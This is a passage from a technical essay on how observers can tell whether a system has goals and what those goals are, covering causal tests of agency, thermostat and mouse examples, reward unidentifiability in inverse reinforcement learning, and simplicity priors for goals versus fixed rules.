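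Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price on learning that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. They argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does. They add that the method has little data to use when a system makes a single choice between two actions, since a description in terms of a goal can hardly be shorter than the choice itself.

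### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a single choice of this kind, in which a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The causal graph is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's choice, X is its position and U is its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

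If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.

Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of the three variables, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. A mechanism need not be anything inside the system. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the utility, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. Researchers who use causal models often assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, making the ice more slippery doesn't move the cheese. The mouse's decision rule is an exception if the mouse adjusts it to p and q.

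The mouse can adjust only if it can find out what has changed. Suppose the experimenter puts it on the ice repeatedly, and it learns from each round. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single round, after it has finished learning, is an intervention on X, and the mouse cannot adapt to it. Changing where the cheese usually is across all rounds is an intervention on a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about. The experimenter then waits for the learning to settle, which would strictly take infinitely many rounds, and measures the new rule.

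Three mice that all choose right in the original world can respond quite differently to such changes:

| p | q | Mouse that wants the cheese | Mouse that wants the right-hand square | Mouse that always chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right | right | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | left | right | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | right | left | right |

McGregor and colleagues' theorem about deterministic policies applies to one policy at a time, which here means one row. The causal test compares rows and assumes that the mouse has learned the true p and q in each. Otherwise, a mouse that chose left in the second row might want the right-hand square and wrongly believe that the ice had changed.

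How an agent adapts can also reveal a lot about its surroundings. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), a doctor treats patients whose diseases the observer cannot see. The observer can work out how the diseases occur together and which causes which by curing a disease throughout the population and watching how the doctor's treatment policy changes. In simulations with randomly chosen diseases, this recovered the causal structure with high accuracy, even when the simulated doctors sometimes chose the worse treatment. However, this method recovers the structure of the doctor's environment, not the doctor's goal.

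### Finding the decision and the utility

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm starts with no labels for which variables are decisions or utilities. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other changes. For the mouse that wants the cheese, this gives arrows from D to X and from X to U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows from both p and q to the decision rule.

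These arrows show that the mouse adapts, but not whether it cares about the cheese or about its position. To find out, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position and lets the mouse learn this. The mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so the experimenter has no further link to cut, and the mouse keeps adjusting to q.

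The experimenter can also check whether the mouse adapts for the sake of what its choice brings about, by making the position independent of the choice. No rule is then better than any other, so the mouse has no reason to adjust. This check excludes things that change without purpose. A wheel may turn more slowly in a wet climate because it rusts, but it would rust just as much if someone jacked it up so that its turning moved nothing.

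Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it passes both checks. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. In this example the only terminal arrow runs from q to the decision rule, so U is a utility, D is a decision and X is neither. If there are several decisions, the algorithm assigns those connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

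Maximum entropy goal-directedness could not separate means from ends in this way. An experimenter can separate them for the corridor robot by making charging no longer depend on the robot's position. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may change with circumstances, and that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that happen to predict behaviour in familiar conditions.

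The finished graph doesn't show whether the mouse seeks cheese or avoids it. A mouse that avoided cheese would also change its rule whenever the cheese moved, so its graph would have the same arrows. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to look at how the rule changes as well as whether it does.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a utility as a function of the variables instead of a variable in the graph, so one agent can want more bicycles in the world and another fewer. They point out that every variable then counts as an agent with a constant utility, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rusting wheel would still count as a non-trivial agent, because it turns differently in different climates and any way of turning is optimal under a constant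 utility. Kenton and colleagues' check on what the choice brings about does exclude the wheel.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct graph under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best rule after every intervention and never switch between equally good rules without a reason. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. The theorem also requires different agents to have separate utilities. When a human and a robot assistant share a utility, the algorithm wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Because the theorem assumes that agents optimise, it shows that the experiments would find such agents, but not that everything with a goal behaves this way.

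### Thermostats and their makers

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, Kenton and colleagues don't consider it an agent. They do consider the thermostat together with the process that created it an agent, because its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change.

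Kenton and colleagues say the same about policies that come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer learns. They conclude that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from whatever created it.

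That is a plausible account of where the goal came from, but it doesn't show that the finished product has a goal. If a plumber picked the rock to block the pipe, they would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The plumber and the rock together therefore pass the test, but few people would conclude that the rock itself has the goal of blocking the pipe.

### A heater wired backwards

In the simple model of a house, the forgetful thermostat turns the heater on only when the reading is cold, which keeps the temperature alternating between cold and ok. Once the heater is wired backwards, the temperature falls while the heater is on and rises while it is off. If the room is cold at that point, it stays cold because the thermostat keeps the heater on. If the room is ok, it becomes hot and stays hot because the thermostat keeps the heater off.

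A self-correcting version can notice the fault. In an ordinary house, the room is never cold just after a step with the heater on, or hot just after a step with it off. Either reading shows that the heater works backwards, and the device then swaps on and off in its rule. In a rewired house the opposite combinations show that someone has repaired the heater, and the device swaps them back. Its complete behaviour fits in a small table:

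| Rule in force and last setting | Cold | Ok | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal, on | off, rule becomes reversed | off | off |
| normal, off | on | off | on, rule becomes reversed |
| reversed, on | off | on | off, rule becomes normal |
| reversed, off | on, rule becomes normal | on | on |

No two rows give the same settings for all three readings, so none of the four states can merge. The forgetful thermostat has one causal state and its self-correcting version has four. Because the rewiring shows up in the readings, the device's response to it is part of the ε-transducer, even if nobody rewires the heater.

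Self-correction does not always add states, however. The thermostat that keeps its last setting when the reading is ok has two causal states. A version made self-correcting in the same way reverses the heater's setting at every cold or hot reading and leaves it alone at ok. The designer might include a bit for "normal" or "reversed", but the settings would never depend on it, so minimising the model would remove it and again leave two states. The new device differs from the old one only when the room is cold after heating or hot after a step without heating, neither of which happens in an ordinary house. An observer could find the adaptation by reading the whole table, but not by counting states.

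The four-row table can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, the device replaces a rule that no longer works, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. In the second, the device follows the same rule before and after the rewiring, because the table already specifies what to do after every possible sequence of readings.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, prove that both kinds of description are always available. They define an agent as a function λ that assigns probabilities to actions after each history h, and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. They then consider a learning rule σ, which picks one of a set of simpler policies after each history, so that

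λ(h) = σ(h)(h).

The agent does whatever the selected policy would do after that history. For any agent in any environment, infinitely many sets of policies exclude the agent itself but reproduce its behaviour by switching between policies. Even the forgetful thermostat can be said to switch between "always on" and "always off" as the temperature changes. The self-correcting device's four states are therefore not evidence that it adapts in a sense incompatible with following a fixed rule.

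In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the choice between the two interpretations depends on what counts as a round. If a round is one reading and one setting, the decision rule is whichever rule is in force, which changes after the rewiring, and the device fits their informal definition of an agent. If a round is the device's whole working life, the decision rule is the complete table, which stays the same, and the device doesn't fit the definition unless we include its makers.

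### Changes that the readings do not disclose

If someone moves the corridor robot's charger to the left-hand end, the sensor readings stay the same and the robot keeps stepping right, like the wheel with the same ε-transducer. Testing more inputs would not help, because no sequence of readings indicates where the charger is.

To see a difference, an experimenter has to vary the process that produced each system. If the robot's policy came from training, the same training with the charger on the left would produce a robot that always steps left. If the factory makes right-turning wheels regardless of what is at the end of the corridor, moving the charger does not change the wheel. The causal view can therefore distinguish between two systems with the same ε-transducer, because it uses evidence from outside their behaviour. When a round is the system's whole life, the ε-transducer describes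 a single decision rule. The test also requires information about how that rule would have varied with the environment, which the ε-transducer does not contain.

Kenton and colleagues note that experiments that change what actions do are easy to run in software, where a researcher can retrain a policy in an altered simulation. For a thermostat, a researcher can ask the designers what they would have done if its actions had different effects. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a bacterium, so any claim about how it would have turned out must rest on indirect evidence.

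Including the creation process in the test can also give different results for two systems that will never behave differently. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce an exact copy of the trained robot's policy. The original passes when the test includes its training, but the copy fails because moving the charger would not have changed the random numbers. This distinction makes sense if the question is whether the robot's success was an accident, but it doesn't help predict what either robot will do next.

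### Choosing the variables and the boundary

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their own mouse example has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice but no labelled mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent only after someone adds them. Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), says the definition of an agent works well when variables divide neatly into mechanisms and non-mechanisms. Even if a graph without mechanisms simply omits the relevant experiments, the experimenter still has to decide which experiments to include, as the self-correcting thermostat shows.

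The result also depends on which ordinary variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the correctness of the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. The graphs don't contradict each other, because each describes a different part of the same process.

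Larger systems raise the same issue. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component, the actor, chooses actions to get high scores from another, the critic, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents, neither of which pursues the reward itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a coarser graph, with one agent that pursues the reward, is also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for this, and supply one by working out when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one.

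*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the point from causal variables to every condition for agency. A person's boundary may include the stick in their hand, an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be said to have that goal, so an observer needs some principle for dismissing such goals. Whether a policy adapts depends on which changes count. We can treat every change of output as adaptation, or call the policy fixed because it always responds to the same input in the same way. The paper calls its argument purely philosophical and leaves a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

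It also calls these choices arbitrary, which goes too far. Once the observer has chosen the variables, the boundary and the length of a round, they no longer control the result of the experiment. The observer's purpose can also determine some of the choices. A tenant who wants to know whether the thermostat will still work if the heater is rewired should draw the boundary around the device alone, leaving out its designers, because they won't be there to redesign it.

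## Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If a thermostat does adapt to a rewired heater, the tenant still needs to know its target to predict the temperature. Suppose a system optimises some reward, and an observer knows its complete policy and the environment it acts in. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards would make a given policy optimal. The zero reward is always one answer, because it gives 0 for everything and so makes every policy optimal.

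Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change any decision, and that two rewards with quite different aims may favour the same policy. An observer can set the zero reward aside as uninformative and fix the scale by convention. A world with two rooms shows why rewards with different aims are harder to deal with.

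### Two rooms and two buttons

A robot is in room A or room B, and its sensor shows which. It has two buttons. "Stay" keeps it where it is and "switch" takes it to the other room. The discount is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. Under reward one, the robot gets 1 for every step it begins in B. The best policy is to press switch in A and stay in B. This policy earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 starting from B, and 1 starting from A, where the rewards begin a step later.

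Many other rewards favour this policy. Writing r(A, stay) for the reward for pressing stay in A, and so on, the policy is optimal exactly when

r(A, stay) ≤ ½ r(A, switch) + ½ r(B, stay), and

r(B, switch) ≤ 1½ r(B, stay) − ½ r(A, switch).

An observer can therefore choose any numbers for the two presses the robot makes, as long as the two it avoids are bad enough. The zero reward satisfies both conditions with equality, so under it the avoided presses are just as good as the ones the robot makes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, rule out such ties by assuming that the system takes each optimal action at least some of the time. The robot never presses stay in A, so under this assumption stay must be strictly worse there. Both conditions become strict inequalities, which still allow a wide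 range of rewards.

One way to move around within this range is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. Over a whole path, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the first term survives, so the total changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total from s₀ changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this and a partial converse. Apart from shaping and positive rescaling, any change to the rewards can make a different policy optimal in some environment.

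For the two rooms, let the potential be 0 at A and 2 at B:

| Room and button | Next room | Reward one | Added by shaping | Reward two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | B | 0 | 0.5 · 2 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 0.5 · 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| B, switch | A | 1 | 0.5 · 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

Under reward one, the robot likes being in B. Under reward two, it likes pressing switch in A, dislikes pressing switch in B, and doesn't care where it is. Under both rewards, the robot does best by pressing switch in A and stay in B.

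Suppose an electrician swaps the effects of the two buttons in room A, and the rewards still depend on the room and the button. A robot that optimises reward one will press stay in A, because that now takes it to B. A robot that optimises reward two will press switch for ever, staying in A and collecting 1 at every step, for a total of 2, whereas going to B would earn it nothing.

A robot with a fixed policy would also press switch in A for ever, whichever reward its designer had in mind, and its ε-transducer is enough to predict this. The reward matters when predicting a robot that works out a new policy after the change, or when designing a replacement.

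The example also depends on what the rewards are given for. If reward two gave 1 for moving from A to B by any button, and -1 for moving back, both robots would go to B after the exchange. But in the original rooms, pressing switch in A always moved the robot to B, so its behaviour could not show whether it was rewarded for pressing switch or for moving to B.

### One free number for each state

A policy that always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. A system that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more, if it takes them less often the worse they are. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies such a system, which gets a bonus at each step for acting unpredictably, equal to λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. Its best policy is to choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,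 a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, including future bonuses, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows this policy exactly, along with λ, the discount and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that each action leads to each next state. They prove that the observer can choose any function v of the state, and that exactly one reward then fits both v and the policy π:

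f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s), with the sum over next states s′.

The function v gives the value of being in each state. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward.

In the two rooms, this leaves two of the four numbers free. Suppose that λ is 1, the discount is again 0.5, and the robot presses switch in A and stay in B with probability 0.8 each. If v is 0 in both rooms, the formula describes a robot for which switch is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more than stay when it is in A, stay is worth 1.39 more than switch when it is in B, and neither room is better than the other. If v is 2.77 higher in B, the formula describes a robot with exactly the same policy, but this robot gets 2.77 more for each step in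 B and doesn't care which button it presses.

The ambiguity arises because Q adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows, and only the sum affects the choice. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect set v to a constant. This amounts to assuming that the system does not look ahead, so someone using these methods would conclude that either robot likes pressing buttons.

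The remaining freedom is exactly potential shaping, with −v as the potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this freedom as a property of the model that no estimation method can remove, because two rewards with the same policy produce data with the same distribution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces, where the reward can also vary freely in situations with probability zero.

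Even this much depends on the assumed bonus for unpredictability. An observer who doesn't know the bonus's weight, λ, can't know the scale of the reward either, because doubling both gives the same policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists explain the same formula without any bonus. In their models, a person always chooses the best option, but the choices look random because they depend partly on passing influences that the observer can't see. Under standard assumptions about these influences, the two models give the same choice probabilities, so the observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the system values unpredictability or is responding to hidden influences.

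### Watching the system in a second environment

To separate immediate rewards from the value of what follows, an observer can change what follows. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that have the same reward but different discounts or different environments. They call the pair of problems value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for all states s and actions a,

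holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The marks over the letters on the right refer to the second problem. If the pair is value-distinguishing, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that any reward fits both.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition in terms of reward shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, the original and changed rewards both fit all the data, so the observer cannot choose between them.

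The robot that likes B and the robot that likes certain presses have the same policy when the discount is 0.5. The table shows how they would behave in three other situations, if each robot works out its best policy again:

| Change | Robot that likes B | Robot that likes certain presses |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rises to 0.9 | right button 92% of the time | right button 80% of the time |
| Buttons in A exchange effects | presses stay in A 80% of the time | presses switch in A 80% of the time |
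| Each press fails half the time, and the discount rises to 2/3 | right button 80% of the time | right button 80% of the time |

Here the "right button" is still switch in A and stay in B. In the last row, a press that fails leaves the robot where it is. These failures slow the robot down, but its greater patience exactly offsets this. The observer therefore learns nothing new, even though both the environment and the discount have changed. Whether the observer learns more from a second environment depends on how it differs from the first.

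*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that depend on a list of features. A single environment may leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, because the paths possible in it may not vary every feature separately. If a house is noisy exactly when it is warm, no choice in it can show whether a system's goal is warmth or noise. To tell which it is, an observer needs a house where warmth and noise vary separately.

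Amin and Singh show that if a system never makes mistakes and its reward depends only on the state, observing it in several well-chosen environments can determine that reward up to scale and an added constant. The scale stays unknown because the system's choices don't reveal how much worse the rejected actions were.

All these results require a new policy for each environment. A single ε-transducer contains the policies for both environments only if the robot detects the change of environment and adjusts, as the self-correcting thermostat does. Otherwise, the observer has to retrain the robot or find another robot, and assume that its reward is the same.

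Changing a system's discount may be harder still, and some systems do not discount by a constant factor. Many people would rather have £100 today than £110 tomorrow, but would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30. Researchers often describe such preferences as hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that such behaviour does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the policy that would be best for the agent.

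### Deadlines and rewards for places

A known deadline can distinguish the two robots' rewards, as a second environment can. Suppose each robot starts in A, has two presses, and gains nothing afterwards. On the last press, the robot that likes B chooses either button with equal probability, because it no longer matters where it ends up. The robot that likes certain presses still makes them 80% of the time.

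In 2021 Kim and colleagues proved that a deadline can let an observer identify a reward in environments without chance, and Cao and colleagues extended the proof to environments with chance. The reward must be the same at every step, and the observer must know what the system gains at the end. The system's actions must also lead to enough different combinations of time spent in each state. This last condition fails if, for example, the robot changes rooms at every step, whatever it presses. Adding 1 to every reward in A and subtracting 2 from every reward in B then does not change its choices when the discount is 0.5, so an observer cannot tell the new rewards from the original ones.

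Another way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two rooms, this leaves only the reward that gives the robot 2.77 more for each step in B than in A, apart from an added constant. Behaviour can also refute the assumption. A robot rewarded only for where it is chooses between the same two futures in both rooms, so it must favour the button that leads to B equally strongly in each. If it pressed switch in A 80% of the time and stay in B only 60% of the time, no reward that depends only on the room would fit.

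Cao and colleagues give a general test for environments without chance. Observers can identify such a reward from a single environment if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if the system can reach each in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. A and B are linked because the robot can reach both in one step from A.

Other researchers make assumptions about the form of the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse, meaning mostly zero, or that have a simple structure when written as a matrix. Sparsity alone would not single out one reward in the two-room example, because shaping reward one can produce exactly six rewards with two zeros among their four numbers, including reward one itself and reward two, and none with three. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized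 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one representative reward by a least-squares rule and studies how accurately data can estimate it. This gives the statistician a specific reward to estimate, but nothing in the behaviour makes that reward more likely to be the system's.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

An observer who wants a reward only in order to reproduce good behaviour in the same two rooms can use either reward one or reward two. Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. Let f(R) be the data that reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient if

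f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

Different rewards can produce the same data, for various kinds of data. In a fixed environment, this ambiguity is harmless for most of them if the observer only wants an optimal policy. An exception is a perfect ranking of paths from best to worst, when outcomes depend on chance. Knowing that a system prefers B to C and C to D does not show whether it would rather have C for certain or an even chance of B or D.

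Ambiguity about rewards that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose that a button leads to B or C with equal probability. A reward of 10 for arriving in B and −10 for arriving in C has the same average as a reward of 0 for both, so the two reward schemes have the same effect on every decision. If the button later leads to B nine times out of ten, the averages are 8 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's consequences have changed, behaviour in the old environment puts no limit on the action's average reward in the new one. Their result assumes that rewards may depend on the next state as well as the present state and action, but the two-room example shows that problems can arise without this assumption.

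Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test only shows whether two rewards can lead to different results, not how large the resulting loss would be. They keep every reward that fits the evidence, a set that shrinks as more evidence comes in, and choose the policy whose greatest possible loss across that set is smallest.

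Suppose only rewards one and two are left. In the original rooms, the recorded policy is optimal for both, so its greatest loss is 0. After the buttons in A swap effects, a robot that starts in A and goes to B loses nothing under reward one but 2 under reward two. If it always presses switch instead, it loses 1 under reward one and nothing under reward two. The safest policy is to press switch in A with probability 0.8 at each step and to stay in B after reaching it. This policy loses 2/3 under either reward.

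This figure usefully measures how much the missing information matters, but it depends on the scales of the two rewards. Multiplying reward two by ten would change the figure and the safest policy, but not the behaviour from which the observer inferred the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli limit this problem by adopting the convention that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Unknown beliefs as well as unknown rewards

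So far the observer has known what the buttons do and has assumed that the robot knows too. If the robot may be wrong, even the direction of its preference is uncertain. A robot that wants to be in A, but believes that each button does what the other does, will press switch in A and stay in B. Its readings contradict its belief at every step, but its policy is fixed, so it does not learn from them. McGregor and colleagues' teleo-environments cover cases like this by combining the belief and the goal in one attribution.

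The observer now has to infer eight numbers from the two probabilities in the two-room policy, even if the discount and λ are known. These are the four rewards and, for each room and button, the robot's estimate of its chance of ending up in B. A second environment supplies two more probabilities, but the robot may have four new beliefs about it. Extra environments therefore help much less unless the observer can assume that the system has learned what its actions do. Rawat and Rust describe the full task in economics as inferring the discount, the reward and the beliefs together from a person's choices.

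*General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. It then shows how to derive the world model from a policy and known goals. The result applies to agents that can pursue many simple goals on request, in environments they can fully observe. Such an agent receives its goal as an input, so the observer knows the goal before looking at the behaviour.

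Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that uncertainty about a system's beliefs can remain even when its goal is known and it correctly predicts the effects of its actions. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows how often each leads to a good outcome for patients with high blood pressure and for patients with low blood pressure. The first treatment works for 40% of all patients and the second for 60%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

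These patients differ from people who have that blood pressure naturally, and the system's data don't show how the treatments would affect them. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit all the system's data. Under one model, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Even observers who know the system's goal and all its past behaviour can narrow its estimate of the second treatment's advantage only to between −40 and +80 percentage points. With other numbers, the same method can rule out some choices.

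One kind of experiment can separate goals from mistaken beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers people who choose between short sequences of states and actions. For example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares moving one step left with moving two steps right. The left-hand path is better if only the number of steps counts. A person who thinks it leads to a dead end will still prefer the right-hand path, while one who thinks the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge may prefer to go left.

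Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a sequence by adding up its rewards and then adding a value for the state where it ends:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The value V depends on what the person expects to happen next, and that expectation may be wrong. If two sequences end in the same state, V is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards and not on the person's beliefs about what happens afterwards. In the two rooms, an experimenter could offer a choice between one step of staying in B and one step of switching from A to B, which both end in B. Someone with reward one would choose to stay, because that gives a reward of 1 instead of 0, and someone with reward two would choose to switch for the same reason.

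Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward and a value together explain all such choices, the reward correctly ranks complete futures. They assume that a reward describes the person's preferences, and that the person imagines the future in one consistent way, in which the starting point has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. The proof also needs a known rule for how the choices depend on the scores. Without one, an observer could explain the same choices with a different reward.

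## Whether simplicity can separate goals from rules

Inferring a reward from behaviour assumes that the system has one. The observer could instead describe the robot in the two rooms without rewards, by the rule "press switch in A and stay in B". Behaviour cannot rule out either description because, as McGregor and colleagues proved, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some goal and some beliefs. If both descriptions always fit, only their length or ease of use can separate goals from rules. This would apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

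### A million weights and one goal

The best case for this idea is the Go example from Orseau and colleagues, AlphaGo's policy network. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the network has a million weights of 16 bits each, and that a program stating the rules of Go and the aim of winning takes 10,000 bits. The program is 1,600 times shorter than the weights. It also predicts much about the network's moves, whereas a random sample of 10,000 bits from the weights would predict almost nothing.

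The goal does not predict every move, because the network sometimes plays badly. If recording each move still takes 2 bits on average once the goal is known, the weights become the shorter description after about 8 million moves. A short goal therefore gives the shorter description for records of moderate length, but an exact rule eventually gives a shorter one unless the system pursues its goal almost perfectly.

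A more basic difficulty is that "it wants to win" predicts nothing without a procedure for working out which moves lead to a win. Anyone who can write down that procedure can also include it in a rule.

### The cost of a planner

Orseau and colleagues consider giving every device program d a weight of 2^(−ℓ(d)), where ℓ(d) is its length in bits on some reference machine, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting, called a Solomonoff prior, covers every rule that a computer could follow. The observer can weight goals in the same way.

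Let the planner be a program of c bits that takes a goal u and a history and gives the probability of each action. The planner and the goal together form a program that turns inputs and past outputs into outputs, which is exactly what a device is. Its length is about ℓ(u) + c. The device mixture M_d therefore contains a copy of everything in the agent mixture M_g, with each weight reduced by a factor of 2^c:

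M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_g(y | x).

The agent description can never lead by more than c bits, however long the observer watches. For the Go network, the device mixture can match the goal's predictions without the million weights, because it already includes a program of 10,000 + c bits that searches for winning moves.

A similar argument turns devices into agents. For any deterministic device d, there is a goal that gives one point whenever the output matches d's and nothing otherwise. Stating this goal takes d's program and r extra bits for the comparison. Copying d is then the only best action at every step, so Orseau and colleagues' formula for an agent with an unknown error rate gives T matching outputs a probability of 1/(T + 1). If all the devices are deterministic, adding up those that fit gives

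M_g(y | x) ≥ 2^(−r) · M_d(y | x) / (T + 1).

The agent description can therefore be at most r + log₂(T + 1) bits longer. The logarithmic term, which is 10 bits after 1,023 steps and about 20 after a million, comes entirely from uncertainty about the error rate. If the observer began with a probability of 1/2 that the agent never makes mistakes, this term would be at most one bit.

The numbers c and r depend on the reference language. A planner might take 1,000 bits in one language and 10 in another that has a built-in command for planning. The odds in favour of an agent could then reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in the first language but can never exceed 1,024 to 1 in the second. The limit is constant but can be large, so an observer using one language may get a very confident answer. An observer using a different language may get the opposite answer, and the two may never agree, however much behaviour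 they see.

This is surprising because Solomonoff's prior is known for making such differences unimportant. Orseau and colleagues point out that its initial bias quickly fades as evidence accumulates, since the mixture soon predicts almost as well as the best program in it. This helps with predicting a system but makes it harder to classify, because once both mixtures have learned to predict it well, further evidence hardly distinguishes them.

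The limit on the agent's lead applies only if a computer can run the planner. It therefore doesn't cover AIXI, an ideal, uncomputable agent that plans across all computable environments. Orseau and colleagues mention inferring AIXI's goals as the most general form of their method.

### Restricting the goals or charging for time

One reply is to restrict the lists of possible goals and devices. Orseau and colleagues did this in their grid, where "obey this rule" is not among the goals and no device can plan a route, so the comparison can strongly favour either explanation. But then the restrictions, rather than simplicity, separate goals from rules. They are reasonable when the observer has independent grounds for them, as a biologist does when counting food and safety among a fox's possible goals but not obedience to an arbitrary table of responses.

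The observer could also fix one planner for all systems and leave its length out of the count, since someone studying a thousand robots needs to write it only once. This gives goals little advantage, because a language for rules can also store the planner once and refer to it each time. The saving is then c/1,000 bits per robot.

A more promising reply is that planning takes time. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, gives less weight to slow programs. In a simple version, the observer divides a program's weight by its running time t, so that its cost in bits is

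ℓ(d) + log₂ t.

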